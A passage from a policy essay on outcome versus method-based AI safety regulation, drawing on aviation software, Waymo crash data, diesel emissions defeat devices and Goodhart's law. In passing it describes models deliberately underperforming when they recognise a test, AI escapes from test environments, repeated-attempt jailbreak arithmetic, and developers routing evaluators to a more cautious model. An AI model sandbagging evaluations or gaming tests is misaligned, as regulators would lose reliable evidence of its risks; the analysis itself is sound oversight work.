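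Whether the public is better off when developers use different safety methods or the same one depends on the harm. Suppose there are ten developers, and each available method has an independent 10 percent chance of failing badly. If the regulator makes all ten use the same method, there is a 10 percent chance that all ten fail together. If each developer picks a different method, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent. The expected number of failures is one in both cases. Variety is better when harms are limited and people can learn from them, since the developers that failed can copy the ones that didn't, but it is much worse when a single failure is enough for a catastrophe. The calculation favors the regulator by assuming that it picks as well as the developers do, but a� single required method would still be less likely to cause a catastrophe even if its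 chance of failing were several times higher.

### Methods that outrun rules

Reinforcement learning from human feedback shows how quickly a method can be overtaken by a better one. People rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Schuett and colleagues use a requirement to train models this way as their example of a specific rule. They report that by 2024, research already suggested that acting directly on a model's internal representations of harmful behaviour might be a better way to make it refuse harmful requests. Under their example rule, a developer could have added the newer technique but would have had to keep using the older one, even if it no longer helped.

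Rules do tend to change more slowly than this, but Coglianese and Crum expect performance standards to become outdated along with prescriptive rules, because AI develops so fast. A list of questions about dangerous biology may be a good test of one generation of models and nearly useless for the next. Premise 3 therefore supports outcome requirements only if the authority can keep the stated outcome fixed and update the test separately.

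Legislators can put the lasting aim in law and leave the detail to a body that can revise it faster. In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2026) argue that voluntary consensus standards developed through open processes are the most promising "second-best" approach to governing AI. This approach is faster, but it gives industry some of the influence that worries Dean. Some requirements don't need this flexibility. Schuett and colleagues, for example, think governments can already specify the categories of information that developers must report about their models.

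### Cost, invention and small aircraft

The economic case for stating outcomes is that each firm can use the method that is cheapest for it. Suppose two firms must achieve the same result, and either of two methods would achieve it. The first method would cost Firm A $10 million and Firm B $40 million, while the second would cost them $25 million and $15 million. If the regulator prescribes the first method, the total is $50 million. If it prescribes the second, the total is $40 million. If each firm chooses for itself, the total is $25 million. Letting firms choose can't cost more than prescribing the better method, because each firm could still choose that method. Montgomery and colleagues add that firms with a choice have room to invent cheaper methods, which a design standard may discourage or even outlaw.

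The arithmetic leaves out the effort of proving that a method works. A firm that installs a prescribed part only has to show that the part is there, but a firm that uses its own method has to persuade an official that the method is good enough, and the official has to learn enough to judge it.

The United States made this trade for small aircraft. Part 23 of its aviation rules covers the design of aeroplanes that weigh up to 19,000 pounds and carry up to 19 passengers. Two studies sponsored by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in 2009 and 2013, raised concerns that the rules reflected outdated technology and made new designs slow to certify. A manufacturer with an unusual safety feature often had to obtain a special condition, an exemption or a finding of equivalent safety. Congress ordered a streamlined process in 2013, and the new rules took effect in August 2017.

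GAO's *Aviation Certification* (2020) explains that the FAA replaced 32 detailed regulations on instruments and equipment with a single general requirement that markings be conspicuous and clearly indicate their function. A manufacturer must still show how its design meets each requirement, but it can propose its own method, use an industry standard that the FAA has accepted, or follow the old prescriptive rules. The last two are listed ways to comply, which are published methods that count as meeting an outcome requirement, though other methods are allowed if shown to be as good. The change therefore gave manufacturers more options without removing the old ones.

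The early results were mostly administrative and not very good. By February 2020, the FAA estimated that about 29 projects had used the new rules, were using them or soon would. GAO found delays, and that staff were unsure how much detail to demand from applicants. The FAA couldn't reliably identify every project under the new rules because its tracking system didn't record which version of the rules applied. It also had no measures of the rewrite's effects on safety, cost or innovation, and no plan to develop any. Officials and some people in the industry expected safety to improve, and named technologies that would benefit.

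In 2020 the change had visible drawbacks, and its benefits were still predictions. Some of the drawbacks were probably temporary. The FAA has since published a guide for its reviewers and a table linking each regulation to the relevant industry standards. But it was still filling gaps in April 2026, when it gave GAO new instructions for staff on documenting and resolving concerns about a design. Even a clear fall in accidents would be hard to attribute to the new form of the rules. The same rewrite added new standards on loss of control, the leading cause of fatal accidents in this kind of flying, as the agency's administrator explained at FAA's *Part 23 Press Conference*. New designs also make up only a small part of the fleet for years.

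Part 23 also casts doubt on the assumption that regulators are good at judging other people's methods. The FAA had certified small aeroplanes for decades, yet its staff still struggled to decide what evidence was enough. An AI regulator would start with much less experience and no earlier rules for cautious developers to fall back on.

### Who answers for a bad method

At least in contracts, whoever chooses the method is usually responsible for the choice. The leading American case is *United States v. Spearin*, a 1918 Supreme Court decision. George Spearin had agreed to build a dry dock at the Brooklyn Navy Yard. A sewer ran across the site, and the government's plans required him to reroute it and specified the dimensions, material and position of the new section. He followed the plans. About a year later, heavy rain and a high tide burst the new section and flooded the excavation. A dam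 in a connecting sewer had helped cause the pressure, and the government's drawings didn't show the dam. Spearin refused to continue unless the government accepted responsibility, and the government cancelled his contract.

The Court sided with Spearin, holding that a contractor who must build to the owner's plans is not responsible for the consequences of defects in those plans. Later courts limited this protection to design specifications, so a contractor who promises a result and chooses the method bears the risk that the method fails. This division is sensible because it gives whoever chooses the method a reason to choose well.

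A regulator who prescribes a bad method usually doesn't pay for the damage, because American law largely shields the government from claims over officials' policy choices. The firm that followed the rule may also escape liability, as General Motors did when the First Circuit barred Patricia Wood's claim about air bags. A bad prescriptive rule can therefore leave the victim with nobody to sue. This favours outcome requirements, under which a firm can't so easily blame the rule for a method it chose itself.

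With AI, though, it is often unclear which firm made the choice that mattered. Coglianese and Crum list the model's developer, the source of its training data, the company that adapted it and the person who used it, and warn that a victim may struggle to prove which of them caused the harm. In the UK, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) includes a complaint that powerful developers can too easily pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems. The committee wants responsibility to fall on whoever is best able to prevent the harm. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, would instead shift some responsibility away from developers. Those who opted for certification by government-authorised private bodies would gain protection from tort claims over their customers' misuse.

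Even a perfectly clear rule about who pays would fail for a large enough disaster, because a developer can't lose more than it has. Suppose a developer is worth $500 billion, and each year its model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion a year, but the developer's own expected loss is at most $500 million a year. A safeguard that removed the risk for $1 billion a year would be well worth it for the public, but it would cost the developer's shareholders at least twice as much as it saved them. Insurance would help only up to the amount that insurers could pay, and money can't compensate people who are killed.

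Spearin's allocation of liability is a good reason to state the outcome and make the firm responsible for its method when the harms are ordinary. If a harm is too large for any developer to pay for, the public bears most of the loss no matter who chose the method, and the threat of liability gives the developer too little reason to choose a good one. An outcome requirement can protect the public from such harms only if someone can check the outcome before the harm occurs.

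## Whether the required outcome can be measured

Coglianese writes in The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* that regulating by outcome "can only be as good as a regulator's ability to monitor outcomes". The Signal Corps could time an aircraft with a stopwatch, and a single flight showed whether it met the speed requirement. A safety requirement usually concerns an event that should almost never happen, so a short test without an accident is weak evidence that the requirement has been met.

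### The rule of three

Suppose a product fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and each use is independent of the others. The chance of n uses in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. An inspector who has just watched n clean uses wants to know how large p could still be. The usual convention is to rule out any value of p that would produce such a clean run less than 5 percent of the time. The largest value that survives is the one for which

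(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, the inspector can say with 95 percent confidence that the product fails less than once in 100 uses. Showing a failure rate below one in a million takes about three million clean trials. If one of the trials fails, the total rises to about 4.7 million.

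The test can also reject good products. A product that fails once in three million uses fails a third as often as a one-in-a-million requirement allows, but it would get through three million trials without a failure only about 37 percent of the time. To have a 95 percent chance of passing, it would have to fail only about once in 60 million uses. An inspector can relax the test, but then more bad products will pass. The inspector can make both mistakes rarer only by running more trials.

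All of this assumes that the trials resemble real use and that someone notices every failure.

### A million years on the test bench

Software in civil airliners is commonly required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Such a strict limit is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that, at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

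Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), calculated how long it would take to test a system of roughly this kind. They assumed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, so one copy would run for an average of about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years, and they note that such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

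One way engineers have tried to get around this is to fix each bug as it appears, plot how the failure rate falls, and extend the line. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the failure rate fell from 98 percent of inputs to under 0.1 percent as the testers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required level after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows so much because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, which leaves the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so a clean record from before the repair is weaker evidence about the repaired program. Test results are likewise weaker evidence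 about an AI model that its developer has since retrained.

Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version failed once in a million runs, independently of the others, two would fail together about three times in a trillion. But when researchers tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict, partly because some inputs are hard for any programmer to handle correctly. Measuring the joint failures directly would take as much testing as before. AI developers face the same problem if they stack a refusal-trained model, an input filter and an output monitor and multiply the three failure rates to estimate the combined rate, because a request that gets past the model may well get past a monitor built from a similar model.

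A development method's good record doesn't help much either. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if all we know about a method is that it has produced an ultra-reliable product ten times out of ten, the chance that it will succeed again is 11 in 12. Similarly, they find that an observer who knows only that a product has run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it even odds of running for another 1,000 without failing.

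*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) returned to the subject after faster computers had made it feasible to simulate very large numbers of tests. It concluded that the basic argument still held, because it can be doubtful whether the test set-up and the means of judging the answers can be trusted. It also rejected the idea, which others had attributed to the earlier work, that there is a fixed level of reliability beyond which nobody can verify software. The limit depends on the system and the evidence. Aviation authorities certify software largely by how its makers developed it.

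For AI models, grading the answers is probably a bigger source of doubt than the number of tests. If each answer costs a cent, three million test questions cost $30,000, which a frontier developer can easily afford. But in practice, another model will mostly have to judge which answers were dangerous. If that grader misses one dangerous answer in five at random, the upper bound on the failure rate rises by only 25 percent. But if it misses an entire kind of dangerous answer, a test run with no detected failures puts no upper bound on how often that kind occurs.

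### Driving, the favourable case

Cars are close to the best case for measuring safety outcomes. People drive so much that even rare crashes produce useful statistics, police count many of the crashes, and investigators can usually tell which vehicles were involved. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries for every 100 million miles driven.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as those figures. Showing with 95 percent confidence that their death rate was no higher than the human one would take 275 million miles without a death, which is the rule of three applied to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover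 that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent, for cars about as safe as human drivers, would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet. For injuries, a few million miles without one would be enough. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety before sale by test-driving alone.

Ten years later, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has nearly reached the first of those distances. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. According to Waymo (2026), its fleet now covers more than 4 million miles a week, so 275 million would take about 16 months at that pace. However, Waymo accumulated these miles while running a taxi service on public streets, so they don't refute Kalra and Paddock, who were concerned with proof before release. The public took part in the test, which was tolerable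 because one crash harms few people and the company could expand gradually and watch the results.

Waymo reports 95 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its figures imply about 3 such crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, did its own analysis of about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024 in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It found 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind a person would normally report to the police, and 81 percent fewer crashes with injuries.

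In three cities, Waymo's cars had no serious crashes, so the rule of three applies directly. The rates in this table are serious crashes per million miles.

| City | Miles driven (millions) | Human rate | Highest rate consistent with Waymo's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.22 | 0.35 |

Waymo lists a 100 percent reduction in serious crashes for Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The evidence that its cars have fewer of these crashes than human drivers is strong in Los Angeles and just sufficient in Austin. In Atlanta, the cars could be worse than human drivers and still have had no serious crashes, because human drivers would have averaged fewer than two over the same distance and would have had none about 15 percent of the time.

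Even the combined figures have limits. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths alone. The comparison leaves out freeways, includes no cities that get much snow, and pools every version of the software since the service began. In a message quoted in Jones's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), Lorenzo Strigini accepts Kalra and Paddock's conclusion but notes that their reasoning assumes that the system and the way people use it stay the same. Waymo's software changes, so its record is evidence about past releases and only indirectly about the next one. Waymo uses other methods to decide whether a new release is safe enough, then checks those decisions against the crash data.

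Crashes are also hard to count. The IIHS researchers had to discard duplicate reports and incidents that weren't really crashes. That left 736 crashes across all companies, and they judged that a person would probably have reported only 22 percent of them to the police. They could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company publishes its driverless mileage. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, so the regulator can't calculate crash rates from those reports alone, though it would be easy to require mileage too.

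### As good as a careful human

A regulator that can measure crashes still has to decide how many are acceptable. In the UK, section 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires the transport secretary to draw up principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) explains that the secretary will use these principles when deciding whether a vehicle may drive itself.

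This standard is attractive because everyone roughly understands it and ministers don't have to say how many deaths they would tolerate. But careful drivers are hard to separate from other drivers in crash statistics. Waymo compares its cars with all human drivers, including drunk ones. Kalra and Paddock cite figures in which alcohol played a part in 41 percent of fatal crashes in the US. Excluding drunk drivers would mean removing both their crashes and the miles they drove, and nobody records those miles. Waymo gives this as its reason for not publishing a crash-rate comparison with sober drivers. In some of its other research, it compares its cars with a model of a sober, attentive driver.

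Parliament set the standard before the government had settled how to measure it. In summer 2025, the government called for evidence on several questions, including how safety performance could be measured, according to the *Automated vehicles statement of safety principles consultation*. The UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* gives the second half of 2027 as the target for the detailed regulations.

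The careful-driver standard is too vague to judge a borderline car but good enough for a very safe one. If careful drivers have half as many serious crashes as average drivers, a car that has 30 percent fewer than average fails the test, and a regulator would need good data to notice. A car that has 95 percent fewer passes unless careful drivers are about twenty times safer than average, which seems unlikely.

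Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, want to extend the same idea to AI systems that act for banks, online platforms and other regulated firms. They would let regulators set minimum scores where good performance measures exist, as in reading medical scans. But they point out that most human work has no agreed measure, and that people rely on others in the same trade to judge it. They therefore suggest that an AI system should perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation, so that doctors could judge a medical system much as they judge a colleague. They call this workable for now but accept that it leaves developers and users uncertain.

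Requiring a system to be as good as a careful human does seem workable when the system does one person's job. It is less helpful for the worst harms from frontier models. A careful biologist would never knowingly help someone make a weapon, so the standard comes close to "never", and the regulator still has to prove that something almost never happens. A model's mistakes are also easier to exploit than a person's. A biologist may become suspicious after one or two conversations with someone trying to trick them, but that person can often start again with a model as if nothing had happened.

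### Walls that leaked years later

New Zealand adopted a performance-based building code in the early 1990s. The code required roofs and outside walls to keep out water that could cause dampness or damage, and it required the structure of most buildings to last at least 50 years. An owner can easily tell when a building has failed either requirement, but an inspector can't tell whether a new house will fail later just by seeing that its walls are dry.

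Many builders of the period fixed a smooth, plaster-like cladding directly over a timber frame, often on houses with little or no roof overhang. Rain got in through cracks and around windows, and it could not easily drain or dry out because there was no gap behind the cladding. Much of the timber had no preservative treatment, so it rotted faster. The damage stayed hidden inside the walls, sometimes for years, while builders kept putting up houses the same way. They had been doing so for about a decade when an official inquiry reported in 2002.

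In 2009 PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated for the government that about 42,000 homes were affected, within a range of 22,000 to 89,000, and put the total cost at NZ$11.3 billion. The law barred most claims more than ten years after the building work, so some owners discovered the rot too late to sue. Coglianese says only that the performance-based approach "contributed" to the crisis, which is fair, since untreated timber and a fashion in design were also to blame.

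Precise wording would have solved only part of the problem with New Zealand's standards, which the National Academies criticised as too vague to enforce. If the code had set an exact limit for moisture in the walls, most of these houses would have met it on the day they were inspected. A regulator could have learned more by spraying sample walls with water for weeks. It could also have required treated timber and a drainage gap, which an inspector can see during construction. In the mid-2000s the government tightened its published building methods in similar ways.

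Waymo's taxis cover so many miles that a serious flaw in their software would probably show in the crash figures within months. Harms from AI models may take longer to appear, like the rot. If a model gives someone useful advice on a weapon and the attack comes two years later, a developer that releases a new model every four months will have released six more by then, perhaps all with the same weakness.

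### Harms that leave no statistics

Driving safety can be measured because crashes are frequent, countable and easy to attribute. The AI harms that most worry governments have none of these properties. People who misuse a model hide it, and the developer may see the conversation but not what the person does afterwards. If an attack happens, investigators may struggle to tell how much the model contributed and how much came from textbooks or another company's model.

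Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it, is even harder to measure. Smaller incidents have occurred, including the escapes from test environments that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported, but a regulator can't collect statistics on catastrophes. Five years without one would show, by the rule of three, only that they happen less often than about 0.6 times a year. A minister might require that the chance of a given model contributing to 1,000 or more deaths be below one in 100,000 per year. Demonstrating this from the record alone would take about 300,000 model-years without such an event, or 3,000 years with 100 models in service.

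So a regulator has to test models before the harm, and for misuse the obvious measure is how often a model gives in to a dangerous request. Suppose a model refuses 99.9 percent of the time. If the chance of success on each attempt is p, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a safeguard fails independently on each attempt with probability p = 0.001, the chance of at least one failure in k = 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63 percent. After 3,000 attempts it is 95 percent. The average failure rate describes what happens to a typical request, but an attacker can keep trying and needs only one success.

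By the rule of three, an inspector who has run 3,000 clean trials can claim with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. If the true rate is close to that limit, an attacker who also tries 3,000 times has about a 95 percent chance of succeeding. The inspector therefore needs to run many more trials than the attacker will. To show with 95 percent confidence that someone making 1,000 attempts has less than a 5 percent chance of success, the inspector needs nearly 60,000 clean trials.

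Real attempts aren't independent, and this usually increases the risk. An attacker learns from each refusal. Suppose that out of 1,000 ways to phrase a request, 999 never work and one always does. The average success rate is still 0.001, and repeating one of the 999 will never work, but anyone who tries every phrasing will find the one that does. If they post it online, everyone else can succeed on the first attempt until the developer notices and fixes the problem.

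Developers can respond by limiting k. If a developer closes an account after 20 dangerous requests, the chance of success per account falls to about 2 percent, though someone with 50 accounts again has a 63 percent chance. Nobody can limit attempts on a model whose weights are public. A requirement could account for this by specifying effort instead of an average, for example that a skilled team with 200 hours must fail to get the instructions. That test is much closer to the actual danger, but each trial takes a team 200 hours. If ten teams try and all fail, the chance that the next team succeeds could still be as high as 26 percent.

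### What a failed attempt shows

Evaluators also need to know what a model could do if its safeguards failed. They try to draw out its abilities with better instructions, more time, extra software or further training, a process called elicitation. As when testing compliance with a ban on a capability, a single success shows that the model has the ability, but failing to elicit it doesn't show that the model lacks it.

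Ordinary testing can badly underestimate what a model can do. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added the words "Let's think step by step" to the arithmetic problems they gave one of OpenAI's models, and its score on one set of problems rose from about 18 percent to about 79 percent, although the model itself had not changed. Repeating the test with the ordinary wording, however many times, would not have corrected the underestimate.

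The rule of three can't make up for a failed elicitation, because it works only when the tests are a fair sample of what will happen in use. Littlewood and Strigini warn that engineers can't infer a program's reliability in one environment from its reliability in another. With a dangerous capability, the environment includes every technique that anyone will try over the model's life. Some of those techniques don't exist yet, so evaluators can't draw a random sample from the full set. A model might also do worse on purpose if it recognises the test.

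Evaluators can still make a failed attempt more informative. They can give their own team more skill, time and access than a likely attacker would have, and set the limit well below the dangerous level to allow for better techniques later. They can also test easier steps of the dangerous task, on the assumption that a model that can't do those can't do the whole. That assumption is not fully reliable, because models sometimes fail at things people find easy and succeed at things people find hard. These measures make a claim of safety more believable, but none produces a figure like Waymo's crashes per million miles.

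In practice, then, a regulator will use a proxy instead, such as a refusal rate, a score on an exam about dangerous biology, or the number of times a model breaks out of a test environment. Similarly, serious car crashes are rare, so road safety researchers also count crashes in which an air bag goes off. Human drivers in the areas where Waymo operates have about 7.5 air-bag crashes for every serious crash. Waymo's cars had about 80 air-bag crashes, which at the human ratio would mean roughly 11 serious crashes, but they had about 3.

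The proxy erred on the safe side in this case, and researchers could find the error because they eventually had serious crashes to compare it with. The ratio had changed because a new kind of driver has different kinds of crashes. An exam score is a similar proxy for the risk of a biological attack, and the relationship between the two may also change with each new kind of model. Nobody has a count of attacks to check the score against. If the relationship has changed, the regulator may not notice, and developers will still have a strong incentive to raise the score.

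## How firms pass the test without delivering the outcome

Goodhart's law is now mostly known in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Charles Goodhart, an economist then advising the Bank of England, stated the original version in 1975. British officials had tried to steer the economy using relationships between the money supply and interest rates that seemed stable, and the relationships broke down. Goodhart wrote that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

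The psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion in 1976 after studying social programmes. The more people use a number to make social decisions, he wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". In one of his examples, a teaching contractor in Texarkana whose pay depended on pupils' test scores taught them the answers to particular test questions. Campbell's law goes further than Goodhart's because it covers damage to the process as well as to the measure. In Texarkana, the scores stopped reflecting what the pupils knew, and the pupils lost time they could have spent learning.

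### What happens to work that nobody measures

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, economists who both later won Nobel prizes, worked out in 1991 how a reward for one task affects another. A small version of their model fits an AI developer. Suppose the developer does m units of safety work that a regulator can measure, such as training its model to refuse test questions, and u units that no outsider can measure, such as looking for dangers nobody has thought of yet. The same researchers do both. The developer would do 10 units in total without any reward, because it cares about its reputation, and straying from 10 in either direction costs it (m + u − 10)²/2. If the regulator pays b for each unit of measured work, the developer chooses m and u to maximise

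b × m − (m + u − 10)²/2

With b = 0, the developer does 10 units of work and doesn't care how it divides them, so it may as well do what the public would like, say 5 of each. If b = 2, moving one unit of effort from unmeasured to measured work earns the developer 2 without changing its costs, so it keeps moving effort until unmeasured work, u, is zero. It would do the same if b were only 0.01. With b = 2, it then adds measured work, m, until the cost of one more unit, m − 10, equals 2, at m = 12. Total safety work has risen from 10 to 12, but unmeasured work has fallen from 5 to zero.

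Whether the public loses depends on how the two kinds of work combine. If their benefits add up, safety rises from 10 to 12. If each is useless without the other, so that safety is more like m × u, it falls from 25 to 0. Holmström and Milgrom showed that when the unmeasured task is essential in this way, the best contract pays a flat wage with no bonus, even if the other task is measured perfectly.

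A pass mark does less damage than a bonus. If the developer must do 8 units of measured work and gains nothing from doing more, it can still put 2 units into unmeasured work. But if the regulator raises the mark to 12, unmeasured work (u) falls to zero again. The result also depends on effort moving freely between tasks. Frontier developers can probably shift only some of their effort. Researchers specialise, but computing time and the last weeks before a release can go to either kind of work.

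The model assumes that firms at least do the measured work honestly. They can also work on the measurement.

### Engines that recognised the test

In the 1990s, American truck engines had to pass a 20-minute emissions test before their makers could sell them. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required makers to run each type of engine, outside the truck, against an electric motor that imitated the changing loads of city driving. Morriss, Yandle and Dorchak (2004), in *Regulating by Litigation*, explain that the EPA based the test on a survey of 44 trucks and 7 buses in New York and Los Angeles. The EPA had replaced an earlier test that used steady speeds, partly because makers could tune an engine for exactly those speeds. The EPA assumed that an engine that ran cleanly in city traffic would also run cleanly on the highway, which was reasonable while mechanical parts controlled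 the fuel.

Computers made that assumption false. In one engine that a rival manufacturer tested, the fuel injection timing changed once the engine had run longer than the test lasted. The EPA estimated that such changes saved 4 to 8 percent of the fuel, but they also produced more nitrogen oxides, which cause smog. According to the Department of Justice's *DOJ, EPA Announce One Billion Dollar Settlement with Diesel Engine Industry* (1998), engines that met the limit in the test emitted up to three times as much on the highway. Seven companies with 95 percent of the US market had sold about 1.3 million of them. The settlement cost the companies more than $1 billion, including $83.4 million in penalties, with most of the money going to cleaner engines and repairs. Coglianese and Nash, in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, say the extra pollution may have contributed to more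 than 4,100 early deaths.

The Clean Air Act forbids "defeat devices", which switch off pollution controls in normal use, but the companies denied having used any. Caterpillar said it had believed the regulations did not apply to highway driving. Morriss and his co-authors, whose work Caterpillar helped fund, argue that the EPA had tacitly accepted the practice. Much of their evidence comes from a congressional staff report and is hard to dismiss. Mercedes-Benz showed EPA officials data on a competitor's engine in June 1991. A month later, a programmer told the agency that he had been hired to write such software. An EPA employee concluded in writing that makers were using electronic controls to tailor engines to the test. The EPA said it found the problem only in 1997. The legal line does seem to have been unclear, because every engine adjusts itself to conditions, and some adjustments protect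 it from damage. But the need for protection does not seem to explain an adjustment made at the moment a test would have ended.

General Motors had settled a less clear-cut case in 1995. Some of its Cadillacs burned a richer fuel mixture whenever the heating or air conditioning was on, and the official test was run with both off. The cars emitted up to 10 grams of carbon monoxide per mile, against a limit of 3.4. GM had made the change because customers complained of stalling, and it called the dispute a matter of interpretation. *A Historical Review of the U.S. Vehicle Emission Compliance Program* (He and Jin, 2017) reports that investigators then found records showing that GM's technicians had known about the effect on emissions and kept it quiet.

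Volkswagen deliberately designed cars to pass the emissions test without meeting the limit on the road. The Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* describes how its engineers began designing a diesel engine for the American market in 2006 and realised that they couldn't make one that both met the new limit and appealed to customers, so they wrote software to recognise the test. Regulators test a car on rollers, following a published sequence of speeds. The main American sequence lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles, according to *How They Did It* by Contag, Li and colleagues. The software kept the pollution controls fully on as long as the car had followed the sequence so far. Otherwise it reduced them, and the car emitted up to 40 times the limit.

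Around 2012, parts in some of the cars began to fail, and the engineers suspected that the clean mode was overstressing the exhaust system. They responded by changing the software to start every car in the dirty mode and switch to the clean one only when it detected a test. They also made the software check the angle of the steering wheel, because drivers don't steer during a test on rollers. Volkswagen installed this as an update and told regulators and customers that it would improve durability and emissions.

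About 590,000 cars in the United States had the software. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, in addition to settlements of $14.7 billion and $1 billion over the cars.

Anyone who measured the exhaust on the road could have caught either scheme. Leo Breton, an EPA engineer, had built a portable instrument for other research, and his colleagues noticed the truck engines' behaviour while driving a couple of trucks around Virginia with it. A tip from a competitor also helped. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, paid for the road tests that exposed Volkswagen. American regulators had not been choosing diesel cars for their own checks because so few people bought them. Volkswagen offered innocent explanations for more than a year after the tests. It confessed in September 2015, after regulators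 said they wouldn't approve its 2016 diesels.

An AI developer could copy Volkswagen by sending requests from a known evaluator's account to a more cautious version of its model, or by adding extra checks to any prompt that resembles a published test question. An evaluator could probably catch this by buying access under another name and writing new questions. An auditor could also read the software that routes requests. Contag and his colleagues similarly examined 926 versions of car engine-control software and found potential defeat devices in 406.

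### What regulators did to the tests

After the 1998 settlement, the EPA and California developed emissions limits that apply on the road. DieselNet's *NTE (Not-To-Exceed) Testing* explains that testers average a truck's emissions over periods of at least 30 seconds of ordinary driving, and that the average for every valid period must stay under a limit. That limit is generally 1.25 or 1.5 times the laboratory one, according to He and Jin. The test has no fixed sequence of speeds for software to recognise.

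But the EPA's road test excluded driving at low power, in some cold conditions, and whenever the exhaust-cleaning equipment was below 250°C. Less than 10 percent of the data from a typical truck counted. Driving at low load, much of which was excluded, could produce more than half of a truck's nitrogen oxides over a working day. The road test worked well for highway cruising, which the laboratory test of city driving had missed, but it missed much of the slow driving. The EPA has replaced the road test with a broader method starting with the 2027 model year, almost three decades after the settlement.

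Regulators reacted faster to Volkswagen. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the agency first formally accused the company on 18 September 2015 and announced screening for defeat devices a week later. It told carmakers that it might test any car in any conditions drivers could reasonably be expected to meet. Volkswagen also had to test its own cars with the kind of portable equipment that had been used to detect its violations.

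A regulator can weaken an outcome requirement without changing the numerical limit. Most truck makers meet the nitrogen oxide limit by injecting a fluid into the exhaust, and drivers must keep refilling the tank. The engine would run well with the tank empty, so makers must design it to lose power or speed if the driver ignores a long series of warnings. In July 2026 the EPA proposed to keep the warnings but drop the loss of power. A new engine would pass the same laboratory test with or without this change. NRDC's *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026), filed with seven other groups that oppose the change, estimates that if 2 percent of heavy road vehicles ran without the fluid, the whole fleet's nitrogen oxide emissions up to 2055 would rise by 21 to 38 percent. Campaigners chose the assumptions, but the arithmetic is plausible because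 an engine without the fluid can emit 10 to 100 times as much.

### Strengthening the side that gets hit

Firms can also improve only what a test covers, without deceiving anyone. In 2012 the IIHS, the insurers' institute that analysed Waymo's crashes, began rating cars on a crash in which the driver's-side quarter of the front hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour. Makers strengthened their cars, many of which soon earned the top rating, "good". In 2016 the institute repeated the test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with that rating. Only one, a Hyundai Tucson, would have rated "good" again, while three would have rated "acceptable", two "marginal" and one, the Toyota RAV4, "poor". The barrier pushed 13 inches further into the RAV4's passenger side than into its driver's side, and the passenger door opened.

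No maker broke a law, since the ratings are voluntary. The institute said it had encouraged makers to start with the driver's side if that got improvements into more cars sooner, which makes sense because every car has a driver and many have no front passenger. But some makers stopped there. A few models had visible reinforcement on only one side, but others looked symmetrical and still did worse on the passenger's side, which only a crash test could reveal. The institute began rating the passenger's side in 2017, and designs improved there as well.

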